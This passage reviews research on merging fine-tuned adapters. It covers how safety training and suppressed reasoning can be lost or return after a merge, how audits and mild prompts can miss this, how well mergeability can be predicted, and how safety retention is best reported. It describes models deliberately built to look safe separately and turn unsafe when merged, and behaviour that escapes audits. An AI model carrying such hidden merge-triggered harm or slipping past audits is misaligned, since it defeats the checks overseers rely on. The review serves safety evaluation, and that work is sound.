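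The researchers also looked for the lost skill inside the merged models. Of the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that the grading specialist needed, 49% to 65% were still necessary after merging, even though the skill was gone. An audit that only checked whether the important components were still in use could therefore have wrongly concluded that the skill had survived.

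In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) combined two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one trained on medical text and the other on following instructions. Zou mixed them in different proportions and told the model not to show its reasoning. As the medical adapter's share grew, the model again began to write out its reasoning, which the instruction adapter had suppressed.

This example is weaker than it first seems. Zou reports a 3- to 15-fold increase after merging, but the calculation compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't show that mixing them created a new fault. The measure counts signs of reasoning such as "Step 1", which reflect format rather than harm. The experiment does suggest that one adapter's good behaviour may be lost when another adapter takes a larger share of the mixture.

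The results also depended on the prompt's wording. An unmodified Qwen3-8B showed its reasoning in 1% to 2% of answers when the prompt mildly discouraged it, and in 64% to 72% when a stricter prompt named the forbidden marker. An auditor who used only the milder prompt would have thought the behaviour was nearly absent.

These failures were accidental, but *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can deliberately build models that appear safe separately and become unsafe when merged. Testing only the merged model isn't enough either, because broad misalignment can fade in a merge while narrower harm remains.

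### Predicting whether a merge will work

Developers could avoid much of this testing if they could predict which adapters will merge well. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that how well an adapter merges depends mainly on the adapter itself. They trained 639 adapters that each corrected one fact a small language model had got wrong. They then merged each adapter with randomly chosen others several times and counted how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the original model had come close to the right answer.

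If the same holds for safety, an adapter that slightly strengthens a model's existing refusals should survive merging better than one that teaches refusal from scratch. This is a guess, because Rahamim and colleagues measured only knowledge and task accuracy.

They also took the adapters that had survived every merge and combined them with weaker partners, and the corrections still held. Because these adapters were selected for surviving with any partner, the result is weaker evidence about an adapter that survives half the time, for which the choice of partner could matter a great deal.

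In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found instead that the best predictors of a merged model's accuracy depended on the merging rule. They merged pairs of image classifiers trained on 20 tasks and tried to predict the accuracy of the result from 28 measurements of each pair. Two models that merged well under one rule could do badly under another. The most consistent warning sign was a large difference between the two models' gradients, which show how each would need to change to reduce its errors.

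On tasks left out of the fitting, predicted and actual results had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.70. Even at 0.70, the predictions account for only about half of the variation. They can help rule out some poor pairs before merging, but they aren't accurate enough to approve a pair without testing it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a pair can satisfy their general conditions and still merge badly.

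Neither study measured safety, and their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One used language-model adapters that mostly held a single fact each. The other used image classifiers trained on whole tasks, which have more opportunity to interfere with one another.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, do include safety adapters, and propose predicting conflicts from the first tenth of training. Their scores come from a simulator and small pilot runs, so they are no evidence of how well this would work in practice. Their advice on reporting is more useful. For each skill, including safety, they calculate

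retention = (score after merging − original score) / (score of the adapter alone − original score)

and recommend reporting the lowest retention as well as the average. Suppose four skills each keep 95% of their improvement and safety keeps 40%. The average is 84%, which looks acceptable, although most of the safety training has gone. Tang and colleagues also recommend treating safety as protected, so that a gain in another skill cannot make up for its loss. For the same reason, over-refusal needs a figure of its own.

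They add that three adapters can conflict even when every pair of them merges well. Ten adapters form only 45 pairs, but passing all 45 tests would not show that the ten work together.
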